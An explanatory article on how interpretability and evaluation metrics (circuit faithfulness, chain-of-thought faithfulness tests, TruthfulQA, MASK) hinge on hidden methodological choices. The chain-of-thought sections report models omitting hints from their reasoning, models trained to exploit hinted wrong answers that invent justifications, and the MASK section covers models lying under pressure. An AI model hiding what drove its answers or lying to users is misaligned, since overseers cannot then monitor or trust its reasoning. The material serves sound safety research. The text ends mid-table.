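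The comparison of losses is less reliable than the comparison of errors, because the confidence intervals for the two models' loss scores overlapped and the SAEs had little training. In the post's longer runs, which trained SAEs with 32 active features for ten times as long, the larger model came out slightly ahead on loss as well. The result shows that a changing denominator can hide a growing error, but it doesn't establish that SAEs preserve the behaviour of larger models less well.

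### Circuit faithfulness

Circuit faithfulness uses the same idea. It is the share of the model's task performance that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit.

The most studied example is a circuit in GPT-2 for indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John buys flowers for someone, and it should predict "Mary". Wang and colleagues, who described the circuit in a 2023 paper, measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one. They defined faithfulness as

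logit difference with only the circuit intact / logit difference of the full model

expressed as a percentage. If the full model's difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3, the circuit is 75% faithful.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices behind such a score.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Layers, attention heads, neurons or SAE features |
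| What to ablate | Components (nodes), connections between them (edges) or whole paths through the model |
| Replacement value | Zero, the mean, random noise or activations from another input |
| Token positions | Every position, or only positions that the circuit leaves out |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or restore a damaged one |
| Which part to change | The circuit itself, or everything outside it |

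One study compared seven well-known papers and found that no two made the same six methodological choices. It then retested three published circuits, including the one for indirect object identification, under different ablation methods. Seemingly minor changes often led to significantly different scores.

### Nodes and edges

One of those changes is to ablate edges instead of nodes. A node is a component such as an attention head, and an edge is a connection that carries its output to one later component. A circuit defined by edges makes a narrow claim, for example that head A matters because of what it sends to head B. If researchers ablate only the nodes outside the circuit, head A still sends its output to the circuit's other heads, including through connections that the circuit leaves out. The test then covers a larger circuit than the one they described. Ablating the edges outside the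 circuit blocks those connections.

To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4. The edges in the circuit contribute 2.4, and other edges between the same heads contribute 1.2. Ablating the nodes outside the circuit leaves 3.6, for a faithfulness of 90%, while ablating the edges outside it leaves 2.4, for 60%. If the extra edges lowered the logit difference, ablating edges would give the higher score.

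Miller and colleagues point out this mismatch in the best-known case, where Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes. The published score therefore doesn't quite measure the faithfulness of the circuit in the diagram.

### What the ablation asks of a circuit

The replacement value determines how much of the model's behavior the circuit must reproduce on its own. Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies between the test sentences. If every sentence has the same structure and only the names change, the ablated components still indicate that the next word should be a name, and the circuit only has to pick the right one. Zero ablation also removes the shared information, so the circuit must supply the grammar too. The same circuit could therefore pass under mean or resample ablation and fail under zero ablation, with no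 error in either measurement.

The choice of baseline can even change which component appears responsible. *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* tested which attention head most influenced one SAE feature, and the answer depended on the type of ablation. The post covers one claim about one layer of one model, so it does not show how often this happens.

Redwood's researchers preferred resample ablation. They argued that zero and mean ablation can put a model in a state it never reaches on real text, with unpredictable effects on its performance. They gave the example of a component with a backup that activates only when the component's output is zero. Zero ablation activates the backup, so performance barely changes and the component looks unimportant. Resample ablation replaces the component's activations with those from another input, which carry the wrong information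 but don't activate the backup, so performance drops and shows that the component matters.

Researchers who use resample ablation must still choose its direction. They can run the model on the normal sentence and replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a sentence with other names, or run it on the other sentence and restore the circuit's activations from the normal one. Both tests measure whether the circuit's output resembles the full model's, but Miller and colleagues note that the second, unlike the first, lets information from the normal sentence pass through connections outside the circuit.

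Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, so different ablations can have different best circuits, and they do not recommend one method for every purpose. This fits the idea of an estimand. "These heads choose the name, given a sentence of this form" and "these heads can complete the sentence without the rest of the model" are different claims. Each calls for its own ablation, so readers cannot tell which claim a percentage supports unless the paper reports the ablation.

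### Scores outside the range from 0 to 1

Later papers changed the formula as well. Instead of dividing one logit difference by the other, many subtract the performance of a model with every component ablated:

faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

This formula has the same form as loss recovered. If the logit difference is 3 for the circuit, 4 for the full model and 2 for the fully ablated model, the older formula gives 75% and this one gives 50%. The two agree when the fully ablated model's logit difference is 0.

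Neither version of the score is a true share. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit that processes one kind of ambiguous sentence in a small Pythia model. A circuit can score above 1, beating the full model, if it leaves out components that push towards the wrong answer. A circuit in a Gemma model scored 0.07. Its score approached 1 slowly and unevenly as the researchers lowered the threshold for including features, so it partly depended on the threshold they chose.

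According to the same paper, researchers sometimes make another hidden choice by leaving certain early layers intact whether or not the circuit includes them. For its Pythia circuits, the study left intact only the embeddings (the model's initial representation of each token) and the first layer's features. A team that left more layers intact would be testing a larger part of the model under the same metric name.

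### Two measures in place of one

A score far above 1 could be good or bad. It is good if the aim is to find the components that help a model succeed, and bad if the aim is to reproduce what the model does. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), treats these as separate goals and replaces the single score with two. Both use the faithfulness f of circuits of every size, where k is the proportion of the model's edges that a circuit includes:

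- Integrated circuit performance ratio: CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk, from k = 0 to 1. Higher is better.
- Integrated circuit-model distance: CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, from k = 0 to 1. Lower is better, and 0 means that circuits of every size match the full model.

CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and CMD is the area between that curve and a horizontal line at 1. Averaging over sizes keeps the result from depending on a single threshold. The benchmark measures faithfulness at a few sizes and estimates the areas from those.

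Suppose two methods each produce a small, a medium and a large circuit, and each circuit stands for a third of the range.

| | Small | Medium | Large | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Method Y | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.07 |

A paper that tested only the medium circuits would report a tie. Method X does better on CPR because its large circuit outperforms the full model, and method Y does better on CMD because its circuits match the full model's behavior more closely. If one paper reported CPR and another reported CMD under the same name, their results would seem to conflict.

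*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, explains when each measure is useful. CPR suits a search for the components that make a model good at a task, while CMD suits an attempt to explain everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour. The report also explains how the benchmark measures the size of node circuits and edge circuits on one scale. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including one of its d dimensions counts as including 1/d of them.

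*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that CMD can penalise a method for finding components that matter. Some components work against the right answer, and a method that ranks components by the absolute size of their effect will correctly put the strongest of these near the top. Its small circuits then perform badly, which increases CMD.

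Both measures depend on the ablation because they are computed from f. A CMD computed with mean ablation cannot be compared with one computed with resample ablation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) avoids this problem by using the benchmark's own procedure, which lets it compare its method on Llama 3.1 with scores from the original benchmark paper. It reports only CMD for that comparison, so its results show how closely the circuits track the full model but not which method finds the best-performing circuits.

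## Chain-of-thought faithfulness: several tests under one name

Researchers cannot fully observe the computation that a faithful chain of thought (CoT) is supposed to match, so they test for something related to it. Tests of CoT faithfulness have little in common except the name, whereas work on circuit faithfulness starts from similar formulas. The same reasoning can pass one CoT test and fail another.

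### The hint test

The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the tester checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. The score is

faithfulness rate = switches whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches

This test is appealing because the switch shows one thing that influenced the answer, even though the rest of the computation stays hidden.

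The test excludes every question on which the model ignored the hint, and the number left can vary widely. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, gave a small Gemma model 2,376 science questions. The model switched its answer on 2,282 of them when metadata in the prompt contained the hint, but on only 69 when black squares marked the suggested option. Two hint scores for one model can therefore describe almost entirely different sets of questions. The test also checks only whether the reasoning mentions the hint, so a model that mentions it and invents the rest still passes.

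### Corruption tests

A second family of tests alters the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports four such tests on a 175-billion-parameter model from Anthropic, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

- Early answering: cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask for the answer.
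- Adding mistakes: insert an error into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- Paraphrasing: reword the reasoning, in case the original wording carried a hidden message.
- Filler: replace the reasoning with rows of dots, in case the model only needed the extra computing time.

In the first two tests, an answer that never changes suggests that the model had reached it before writing the reasoning. The results depended heavily on the questions. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

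The filler test has since drifted. Lanham and colleagues measured accuracy and found that dots gave the model no advantage over answering immediately. Zaman and Srivastava replaced the reasoning with a single "..." and counted the original reasoning as faithful if the answer changed. The first procedure measures accuracy over a set of questions, while the second classifies each chain of thought as faithful or not, so "filler-token results" from the two papers are not comparable.

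Corruption tests count accurate reasoning as unfaithful if the model could have answered without it. For example, a model that knows a fact may write a correct explanation but give the same answer without it. The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* objects specifically to tests that insert mistakes. If a model is forced to write that the French speak Italian and is then asked what people speak in Paris, it fails the test by answering correctly. Lanham and colleagues themselves write that reasoning produced after the model has decided on an answer can still be faithful, and that reasoning can affect the answer without being faithful.

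### The unlearning test

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, alter the model instead of the text. They train it further to erase the information in one reasoning step, then ask the question again without letting it reason. If the answer changes, the model was probably relying on that information. They count the whole chain of thought as faithful if erasing at least one of its steps changes the answer.

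The final question allows no reasoning, so the test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. This excludes cases where reasoning changed the answer, most of which a corruption test would count as faithful.

The one-step rule also favours long explanations, just as a best-of-k rate favours attackers who try more often. If erasing each step had a 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, a five-step explanation would pass by accident 23% of the time.

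The strength of the erasure matters even more. Zaman and Srivastava tried several strengths on Gemma with a small set of science questions. The share of explanations that counted as faithful rose from 3% at the weakest strength to 100% at the two strongest, but those two also changed about half or more of the answers to unrelated questions. Like Tutek and colleagues, they chose the most effective strength that left at least 95% of unrelated answers unchanged, and 27% of explanations counted as faithful. If they had required only 85% of unrelated answers to stay unchanged, 80% of explanations would have counted.

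| Test | What counts as faithful | Cases it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | The reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed the answer | Questions on which the hint did not change the answer |
| Corruption | The answer changes when the reasoning is cut, altered or replaced | None, but it fails accurate reasoning that the model did not need |
| Unlearning | Erasing at least one step from the model changes its answer | Questions on which reasoning changed the answer |

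The tests can disagree about the same reasoning. In a hypothetical case, a model answers A, then switches to C when the prompt includes a professor's hint. It writes four sentences supporting C without mentioning the professor, so the reasoning fails the hint test. When the tester replaces those sentences with dots but leaves the hint in the prompt, the model still answers C, so the reasoning also fails the filler test. But when the tester erases the information in the second sentence from the model's parameters, the model answers A, so the reasoning passes the unlearning test.

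### Three classifiers on the same traces

Two teams that both use the hint test still have to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, isolated the effect of that decision. Young gave 12 open models 498 questions with five types of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer, and collected the 10,276 reasoning traces in which a model switched to the hinted option. Three classifiers then labelled every trace:

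- a search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", which found 74.4% of the traces faithful;
- a pipeline that ran the same search and sent the remaining traces to three language models for a majority vote, which found 82.6% faithful;
- Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, which found 69.7% faithful.

The gap between the pipeline and Sonnet was much wider for some hints than for others.

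| Type of hint | Traces | Pipeline | Sonnet | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (someone suggests an answer) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model's supposed earlier answer) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Grader (grading information reveals the answer) | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Unethical (improperly obtained information) | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

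The table omits the text search because Young's figures for it conflict. The rates by hint type average to 81.9% when weighted by the number of traces, while the rates by model average to the published 74.4%. The two breakdowns agree for the other two classifiers.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement. On sycophancy hints, the pipeline and Sonnet agreed on 56.5% of the traces. Given how often each of them said "faithful", chance alone would produce agreement on 53.7%, so

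kappa = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

The pipeline alone accepted 883 of these traces, and Sonnet alone accepted 2. A typical disputed trace mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and concludes that the answer is also B. The pipeline accepts this because the text mentions the professor, while Sonnet rejects it because the text presents the professor's opinion as irrelevant to the conclusion.

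Either reading can be right, depending on the purpose. The model had given a different answer before it saw the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is doubtful. That favours Sonnet's verdict if the question is whether the explanation is true. Someone monitoring the model for outside influence might be satisfied with the mention, because it shows them where to look. Young had no human labels, so the study can show how far the classifiers disagree but not which is more accurate.

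The choice of classifier also changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the pipeline, at 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third, and Seed-1.6-Flash came last under both. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

### DeepSeek-R1 at 39%, 75% and 95%

DeepSeek-R1, one of Young's 12 models, scored 94.8% under the pipeline and 74.8% under Sonnet. The best-known figure for R1 is 39%, from the Anthropic study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025). Young correctly describes that figure in the abstract as the rate for hints in general, but in the introduction as the rate for sycophantic hints. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, R1 mentioned the hint 39% of the time on average across all the hint types, and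 Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time.

The distinction matters because R1's overall scores in Young's study are the ones that should be compared with the 39%. Even then, the studies differ in several ways. Young used a different prompt, version of R1 and classifier. Chen and colleagues included some hints that pointed to the right answer. They also tested six types of hint, as *Lie to Me* (2026), Young's companion study, notes, while Young tested five.

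The averages may also be calculated differently. Young pools all the traces, so hint types that cause more switches count for more. Weighting each hint type equally would lower Young's overall rate under Sonnet from 69.7% to 63.3%. An average "across all the different hint types" may well use equal weights.

The two results may also differ in whether they correct for chance. Models sometimes change their answers when the prompt changes slightly, and some of those changes will land on the hinted option by luck, leaving no influence for the reasoning to acknowledge. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer 100 times and acknowledges the hint in 36 of them. If 10 of the switches were luck, the corrected rate would be 36 out of 90, or 40%. Young reports the uncorrected share, and Anthropic's summary gives the 39% without describing a correction. This correction can only raise a score, so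 if the 39% includes one, the uncorrected figure is lower and the gap from Young's results is wider.

The three figures for R1 can't show whether the model became more faithful between 2025 and 2026, because nobody has scored both sets of traces with the same classifier.

### Reasoning that fails one test and passes another

Zaman and Srivastava applied all three tests to the same reasoning, using three small models, three question sets and three kinds of hint (a professor's opinion, metadata and black squares). In every combination, about 80% or more of the answer switches failed the hint test. They then ran the filler and unlearning tests on the failures.

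The table adds up their published counts across all the questions and hints.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed the hint test | 4,570 | 745 | 2,503 |
| Of these, passed the filler test | 24% | 41% | 5% |
| Of these, suitable for the unlearning test | 3,155 | 400 | 122 |
| Passed the unlearning test, out of those suitable | 26% | 76% | 77% |
| Passed the unlearning test, out of all failures | 18% | 41% | 4% |

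The paper's headline result is that, for some models, at least half of the explanations that failed the hint test pass another test. This holds for both Llama models if we count only the explanations that the unlearning test could examine, but for Llama-3-8B those were fewer than 5% of the failures. In about nine out of ten failures, the model had written nothing or only repeated end-of-text markers, so there was no reasoning to test. The hint test still counted these as unfaithful. It therefore exaggerates how often this model's reasoning misleads, and the 77% figure exaggerates how often it is sound. Empty replies cause the same problem in attack success rates.

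Sample sizes also vary widely within the totals. The unlearning test had five usable cases in one combination and none in another.

The judge that looked for acknowledgements also made many errors. In a check of 100 traces, it agreed with human labels 80% of the time but found only 31% of the acknowledgements that people found. Given the published error rates, people must have found about 16 acknowledgements and the judge about 14, with only 5 in common. Misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out, so the judge's overall acknowledgement rate was close to correct even though most of its positive verdicts were wrong. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the other two tests on traces that contained no words from the hint, and the overall pattern remained.

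### Omission and unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test mistakes incompleteness for unfaithfulness. A model's computation runs in parallel across many components, so a short written explanation has to leave things out. An explanation that omits the hint may still describe other steps the model used, and one that mentions the hint may do so even when the hint made no difference. On this view, the test measures whether a model reports the hint, which is useful to know but is not the same as faithfulness.

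To test the idea, they introduced faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k explanations acknowledges the hint. They sampled 128 responses to each question and kept the n responses that switched to the hinted answer. If c of those acknowledge the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. They average this over the questions. If 20 responses switched and 2 of them acknowledge the hint, a random choice of 4 includes at least one acknowledgement 37% of the time.

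They expected the score to rise with k if the omissions came from incompleteness and to stay flat if they came from real unfaithfulness. The score rose for the professor's hint, to almost 0.9 at k = 16 for Gemma but to less than 0.5 for the two Llama models. It barely changed for the metadata and black-square hints, except for one model on one set of questions. By their criterion, the results support incompleteness for one of the three kinds of hint.

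Even the rise for the professor's hint is weaker evidence than it looks. Faithful@k is a best-of-k rate, so it rises with k whenever acknowledgements are possible, even if they are rare. If every response had a 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, the score at k = 16 would be about 0.9, although 87% of individual explanations would omit it. Sampling more explanations also doesn't give any single explanation more space. Anthropic's summary reports that explanations omitting the hint were on average substantially longer than those mentioning it, which counts directly against the idea that models leave out hints to save space.

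Their stronger evidence comes from separating a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning. They took the reasoning a model wrote after seeing a hint, removed the hint from the prompt and measured how likely the model was to choose the hinted option. For the professor's hint, the probability rose in every combination of model and questions, although none of the reasoning mentioned the hint. The hint therefore affected the answer partly through the reasoning, which was not just a justification added after the decision.

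This result may worry safety researchers more than it reassures them, because the text steers the model towards an answer while leaving out where the answer came from. People who monitor a model's reasoning want to find influences they don't already know about, and they would miss one that the text omits. In the study by Chen and colleagues, some prompts said the model had gained unauthorised access to a system and then gave it the answer. R1 acknowledged this kind of hint 19% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41%. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded choosing a hinted wrong answer. The models learned to choose it more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time, and they often made up reasons why the wrong answer was right.

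The two sides disagree mainly about which conclusion a hint score supports. A low score is good evidence that a model's reasoning can leave out something that decided the answer, and Zaman and Srivastava's results do not weaken that conclusion. They are right to object to the further conclusion that the reasoning has nothing to do with the answer, because a low score is poor evidence for it. Their results may not carry over to systems like R1, since the models they tested were small and had no special training in reasoning.

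### Whether larger models are less faithful

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues reported that reasoning becomes less faithful as models grow. They used a simplified corruption test, in which they removed all the reasoning and measured how often the answer stayed the same, with a higher share meaning less faithful reasoning. They compared Anthropic models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model on seven of the eight sets of questions, and was the most faithful of all the models on six. They concluded that models seem to produce faithful reasoning on a given task only when they are capable enough but not too capable.

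They also suggested a harmless explanation, which is that larger models can answer more questions without reasoning. An experiment with addition problems supported this, because answers changed less often for larger models and for easier sums.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the measurement on three families of open models in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. At first they saw similar patterns. In the Pythia family, the model that scored as most faithful had 1 billion parameters, and both smaller and larger ones scored as less faithful. But many of the small models were guessing, and tended to guess the same letter every time. A model that always answers "A" gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it scores as highly unfaithful whatever its reasoning contains.

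To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options, asked again without reasoning and recorded how often the model chose the same letter. The corrected score is

normalised unfaithfulness = (same answer with and without reasoning) / (same letter after shuffling)

Two invented models show what the correction does.

| | Same answer with and without reasoning | Same letter after shuffling | Normalised score |
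|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that favours one letter | 80% | 80% | 1.0 |
| Large model that knows the answer | 80% | 30% | 2.7 |

The large model still chooses the right answer when it moves to a new position, so the letter it gives usually changes. Dividing by a share can't lower a score, so the small model improves only relative to the large one. In the real data, the correction made the pattern in the Pythia models much flatter, but larger Llama 2 models still looked less faithful than smaller ones.

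The correction also exposed a worse problem, which is that the measure is closely tied to accuracy. Accuracy explained 74% of the variation in unfaithfulness between models and sets of questions, up from 2.5% before the correction. The example suggests that this happens because a model that knows the answer repeats it without reasoning, which raises the numerator, and still chooses it when the options are reordered, which lowers the denominator. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the measure is too crude to be very informative about faithfulness, and advised against using it to assess faithfulness.

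The later researchers could not test the original Anthropic models, so they did not show that those models favoured particular letters. Lanham and colleagues' measurements may be accurate, but the later work undermines the inference from "larger models change their answers less often without reasoning" to "larger models give less faithful explanations".

### FaithCoT-Bench and its label codes

One way to avoid such proxies would be to ask people which explanations are faithful. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 reasoning traces from four models on questions about logic, facts, mathematics and biology. Two experts labelled each trace independently, discussed those on which they disagreed or had low confidence, and discarded any they could not resolve. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the subject, but it was measured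 after the discussions.

The experts could not see inside the models either, so they looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps, contradictions and one-sided explanations. Their labels measure whether the reasoning looks like a real derivation of the answer, which is a fourth meaning of "faithfulness". Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test gives reason to doubt that this meaning matches the others, since the steps that mattered were often not the ones people found plausible.

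Shen and colleagues tested eleven automatic detectors against the expert labels. The two language-model judges generally did best. The better one had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 42 to 79 out of 100, compared with 10 to 47 for random guessing. The judges had an advantage because they read the same text as the experts and looked for similar faults, so the result does not show that they can detect hidden reasoning.

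Each trace in the data has a code from 1 to 4 that records whether the answer was right and whether the reasoning was faithful. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that the documentation had swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. They confirmed this by comparing the models' stored answers with the correct ones and checking which reading of the codes reproduced the accuracy figures in the original paper. A public report of the error appeared on 9 July 2026, and the documentation was corrected on 27 July.

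| | Original paper | Released data, correct codes | Released data, old documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, faithful | 189 | 281 | 682 |
| Wrong answer, unfaithful | 204 | 233 | 107 |
| Right answer, faithful | 605 | 682 | 281 |
| Right answer, unfaithful | 185 | 107 | 233 |
| Share of unfaithful reasoning that led to wrong answers | 52% | 69% | 31% |

The labels and the benchmark's overall results were sound, but anyone who trusted the documentation would have concluded that most unfaithful reasoning leads to right answers, when most of it leads to wrong ones. The paper's counts also differ from the released data, for a separate reason. The release has more traces in total but fewer with right answers and unfaithful reasoning, so added traces cannot fully explain the difference.

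With the codes sorted out, Angdembay and colleagues found that whether an answer was wrong predicted the human experts' "unfaithful" label at least as well as any purpose-built metric they tried. Only a language-model judge did better. Bentham and colleagues found the opposite relationship with the corruption measure, under which accurate models look unfaithful. Papers using these two measures could easily report opposite effects of accuracy on "faithfulness" without either making a mistake. The experts may also have judged reasoning more harshly when they knew that the answer was wrong.

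A direct comparison shows the same conflict. One standard metric measures how much the probability of the answer changes when each step is removed in turn, and larger changes count as more faithful. Angdembay and colleagues tested it on pairs of traces, one that the experts called faithful and one that they called unfaithful. The metric ranked the pairs correctly only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Their explanation is that a model that has really solved a problem can recover from a missing step, whereas a justification built around a fixed answer may fail without one of its steps.

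### Naming the test

A claim that a model is "39% faithful" is much less informative than it appears because it omits what was measured. Readers can tell what would confirm or contradict the more specific claim that "R1 acknowledged a planted hint in 39% of the cases where the hint changed its answer." The finding that unfaithful explanations are longer also needs to be reported with its test, because it comes from the hint test. Under a test for messages hidden in a model's choice of words, short explanations might be the suspicious ones.

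People deciding whether to trust a model may need a general answer, which a list of test results doesn't give them. Lanham and colleagues offer a way towards one, in which each test rules out one way for reasoning to be unfaithful and passing many of them builds confidence. That is reasonable if each test has itself been checked. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested several new metrics on two models after establishing independently which model should be more faithful. Every metric showed a statistically significant difference, but one ranked the models the wrong way round. Averaging such scores into a single number would hide this error, along with any trade-offs in training. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, warns that training a model to do better on one faithfulness metric may not improve the others.

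For many safety purposes, the relevant construct is monitorability, which is how well an observer who reads the reasoning can detect things such as cheating or outside influence. Young credits Meek and colleagues with separating it from faithfulness. A model that writes "I will use the leaked answer" is easy to monitor, even if it had already decided and the sentence had no effect on the result. In that case, its reasoning would fail a corruption test. Conversely, *Lie to Me* describes findings that models can appear faithful but still be hard to monitor because they leave out key factors.

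Monitorability needs its own definition for the same reasons faithfulness does. A detection rate depends on the kind of bad behaviour, on who or what reads the reasoning, and on how many false alarms the reader tolerates. Two developers who both report that monitors catch 90% of bad behaviour may have used monitors of very different strength, or counted different behaviour as bad.

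## Honesty scores: lying, accuracy and declining to answer

Tests of honesty face a similar difficulty to tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness, because researchers cannot look up what a model believes. Papers on honesty variously score whether a model's statements are true, whether they match its own beliefs, or whether it declines to answer when it does not know. The same behaviour can count as honest under one definition and dishonest under another.

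| What the model does | States what is true | Answers if it knows, declines if it does not | Does not contradict its belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a misconception that it believes | No | No | Yes |
| Knows the answer but declines to give it | Yes, if declining counts as truthful | No | Yes |
| Knows the answer but states a falsehood | No | No | No |
| Believes a misconception but states the truth to please the user | Yes | Yes | No |

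### True statements: TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans presented in 2022, is a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. A model writes an answer to each question, and a judge decides whether it is true. Declining to answer counts as truthful, so

truthfulness = (true answers + declined answers) / all answers

A model that replied "I have no comment" to every TruthfulQA question would get a truthfulness score of 100%. The benchmark therefore has a second score, the share of answers that are both true and informative. If a paper labels its result only "TruthfulQA", the number could be either score.

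The judge has changed since then. The original judges were people and a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had trained to predict human verdicts. OpenAI retired the underlying GPT-3 models in early 2024, which forced later users to substitute other judges, such as one built on Llama 2.

The question format has changed too. Many papers use multiple-choice versions because they need no judge. MC1 checks whether the model gives its highest probability to the single correct option. MC2 divides the total probability the model gives to the true options by the total it gives to all options. Suppose a model gives 20% to each of two true answers, 30% to one false answer and 10% to another. It scores 0 on MC1, because its most probable answer is false, and 40/80 = 50% on MC2. In 2025 the benchmark's creators released a version with only two options per question. Guessing gives 50% on that version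 but only 20% on a question with five options, so a score of 55% would be poor on the two-option version but respectable on five-option questions.

### Declining to answer: Alignment for Honesty

In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) follow Confucius in defining an honest model as one that answers the questions it knows and admits when it doesn't know. They cannot observe what a model knows, so they use its ability to answer correctly as a stand-in. They compare its answers before and after training meant to make it more honest.

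Their honesty score has two parts. The prudence score covers questions that the model answered correctly neither before nor after training, and is the share of these that it now declines. The over-conservativeness score covers questions that it used to answer correctly, and is the share that it now declines. The combined score is

honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

For example, suppose a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly before training and 40 wrongly.

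| After training | Previously right (60) | Previously wrong (40) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong | 4 | 10 |
| Declines | 6 | 25 |

Prudence is 25 / (10 + 25) = 71%, and over-conservativeness is 6 / 60 = 10%. The honesty score is (71% + (100% − 10%)) / 2, or about 81%. The four questions that the model used to get right and now gets wrong do not lower the score, because Yang and colleagues treat these errors as lost ability rather than dishonesty.

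The score depends on both the earlier model and the model under test, much as loss recovered depends on the ablation. If the earlier model had been weaker and had failed every question that the new model declines or gets wrong, the same answers from the new model would score 84% instead of 81%.

Yang and colleagues score the untrained model by comparing it with itself. Its over-conservativeness is then zero by definition, so its honesty score cannot fall below 50%, even if it never declines and gets most questions wrong. A model that declines every question also scores 50%, so a score of 50% does not mean that a model is honest half the time.

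The program that classifies responses looks for phrases such as "I'm not able to". Some responses contain both such a phrase and the right answer. Yang and colleagues count these as declined in the honesty score but as correct in the accuracy score, so the two scores in one paper follow slightly different rules.

This score cannot detect lying. If a model knows an answer but deliberately gives a false one both before and after training, the formula counts the question as one the model does not know.

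### Contradicting a belief: MASK

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure lying directly. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. It defines a belief as the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pressures it to lie.

The benchmark has 1,500 scenarios, 500 of which they keep private to check whether developers have trained on the public ones. Each scenario concerns a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test has three steps:

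1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to lie, for instance because it is writing on behalf of someone who would benefit. In a separate conversation, the tester asks about the same fact neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions check whether the belief is consistent.
2. A language model reads each response and records which answer to the proposition it commits to, if any. "Some people say" does not count as a commitment.
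3. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. If both are clear and they differ, the scenario counts as a lie.

The program also compares the belief with the true answer, which gives a separate accuracy score.

Some scenarios end without a lie or an honest statement, because the model evades the question or has no consistent belief. MASK's main score treats these as not lying:

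honesty score = 1 − P(lie)

where P(lie) is the share of all scenarios in which the model lies.

Two checks support the method. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automated pipeline's verdicts matched theirs 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied. Its answers matched the pipeline's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases where the pipeline had found a clear lie or a clearly honest statement. This agreement is high enough to show that the test detects something real, but an error rate of about one in seven could shift a model's score by several points if most of the errors were in the same direction.

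MASK can miss lies because it treats a model's neutral answer as its belief. If a model had been trained to deny some fact in every context, its neutral answer would match its answer under pressure, and MASK would not count a lie. MASK also does not measure deception by withholding information.

### Several honesty scores from one test

Suppose a model is tested on 100 scenarios. It is honest in 40, lies in 30, evades in 20 and has no consistent belief in 10.

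| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
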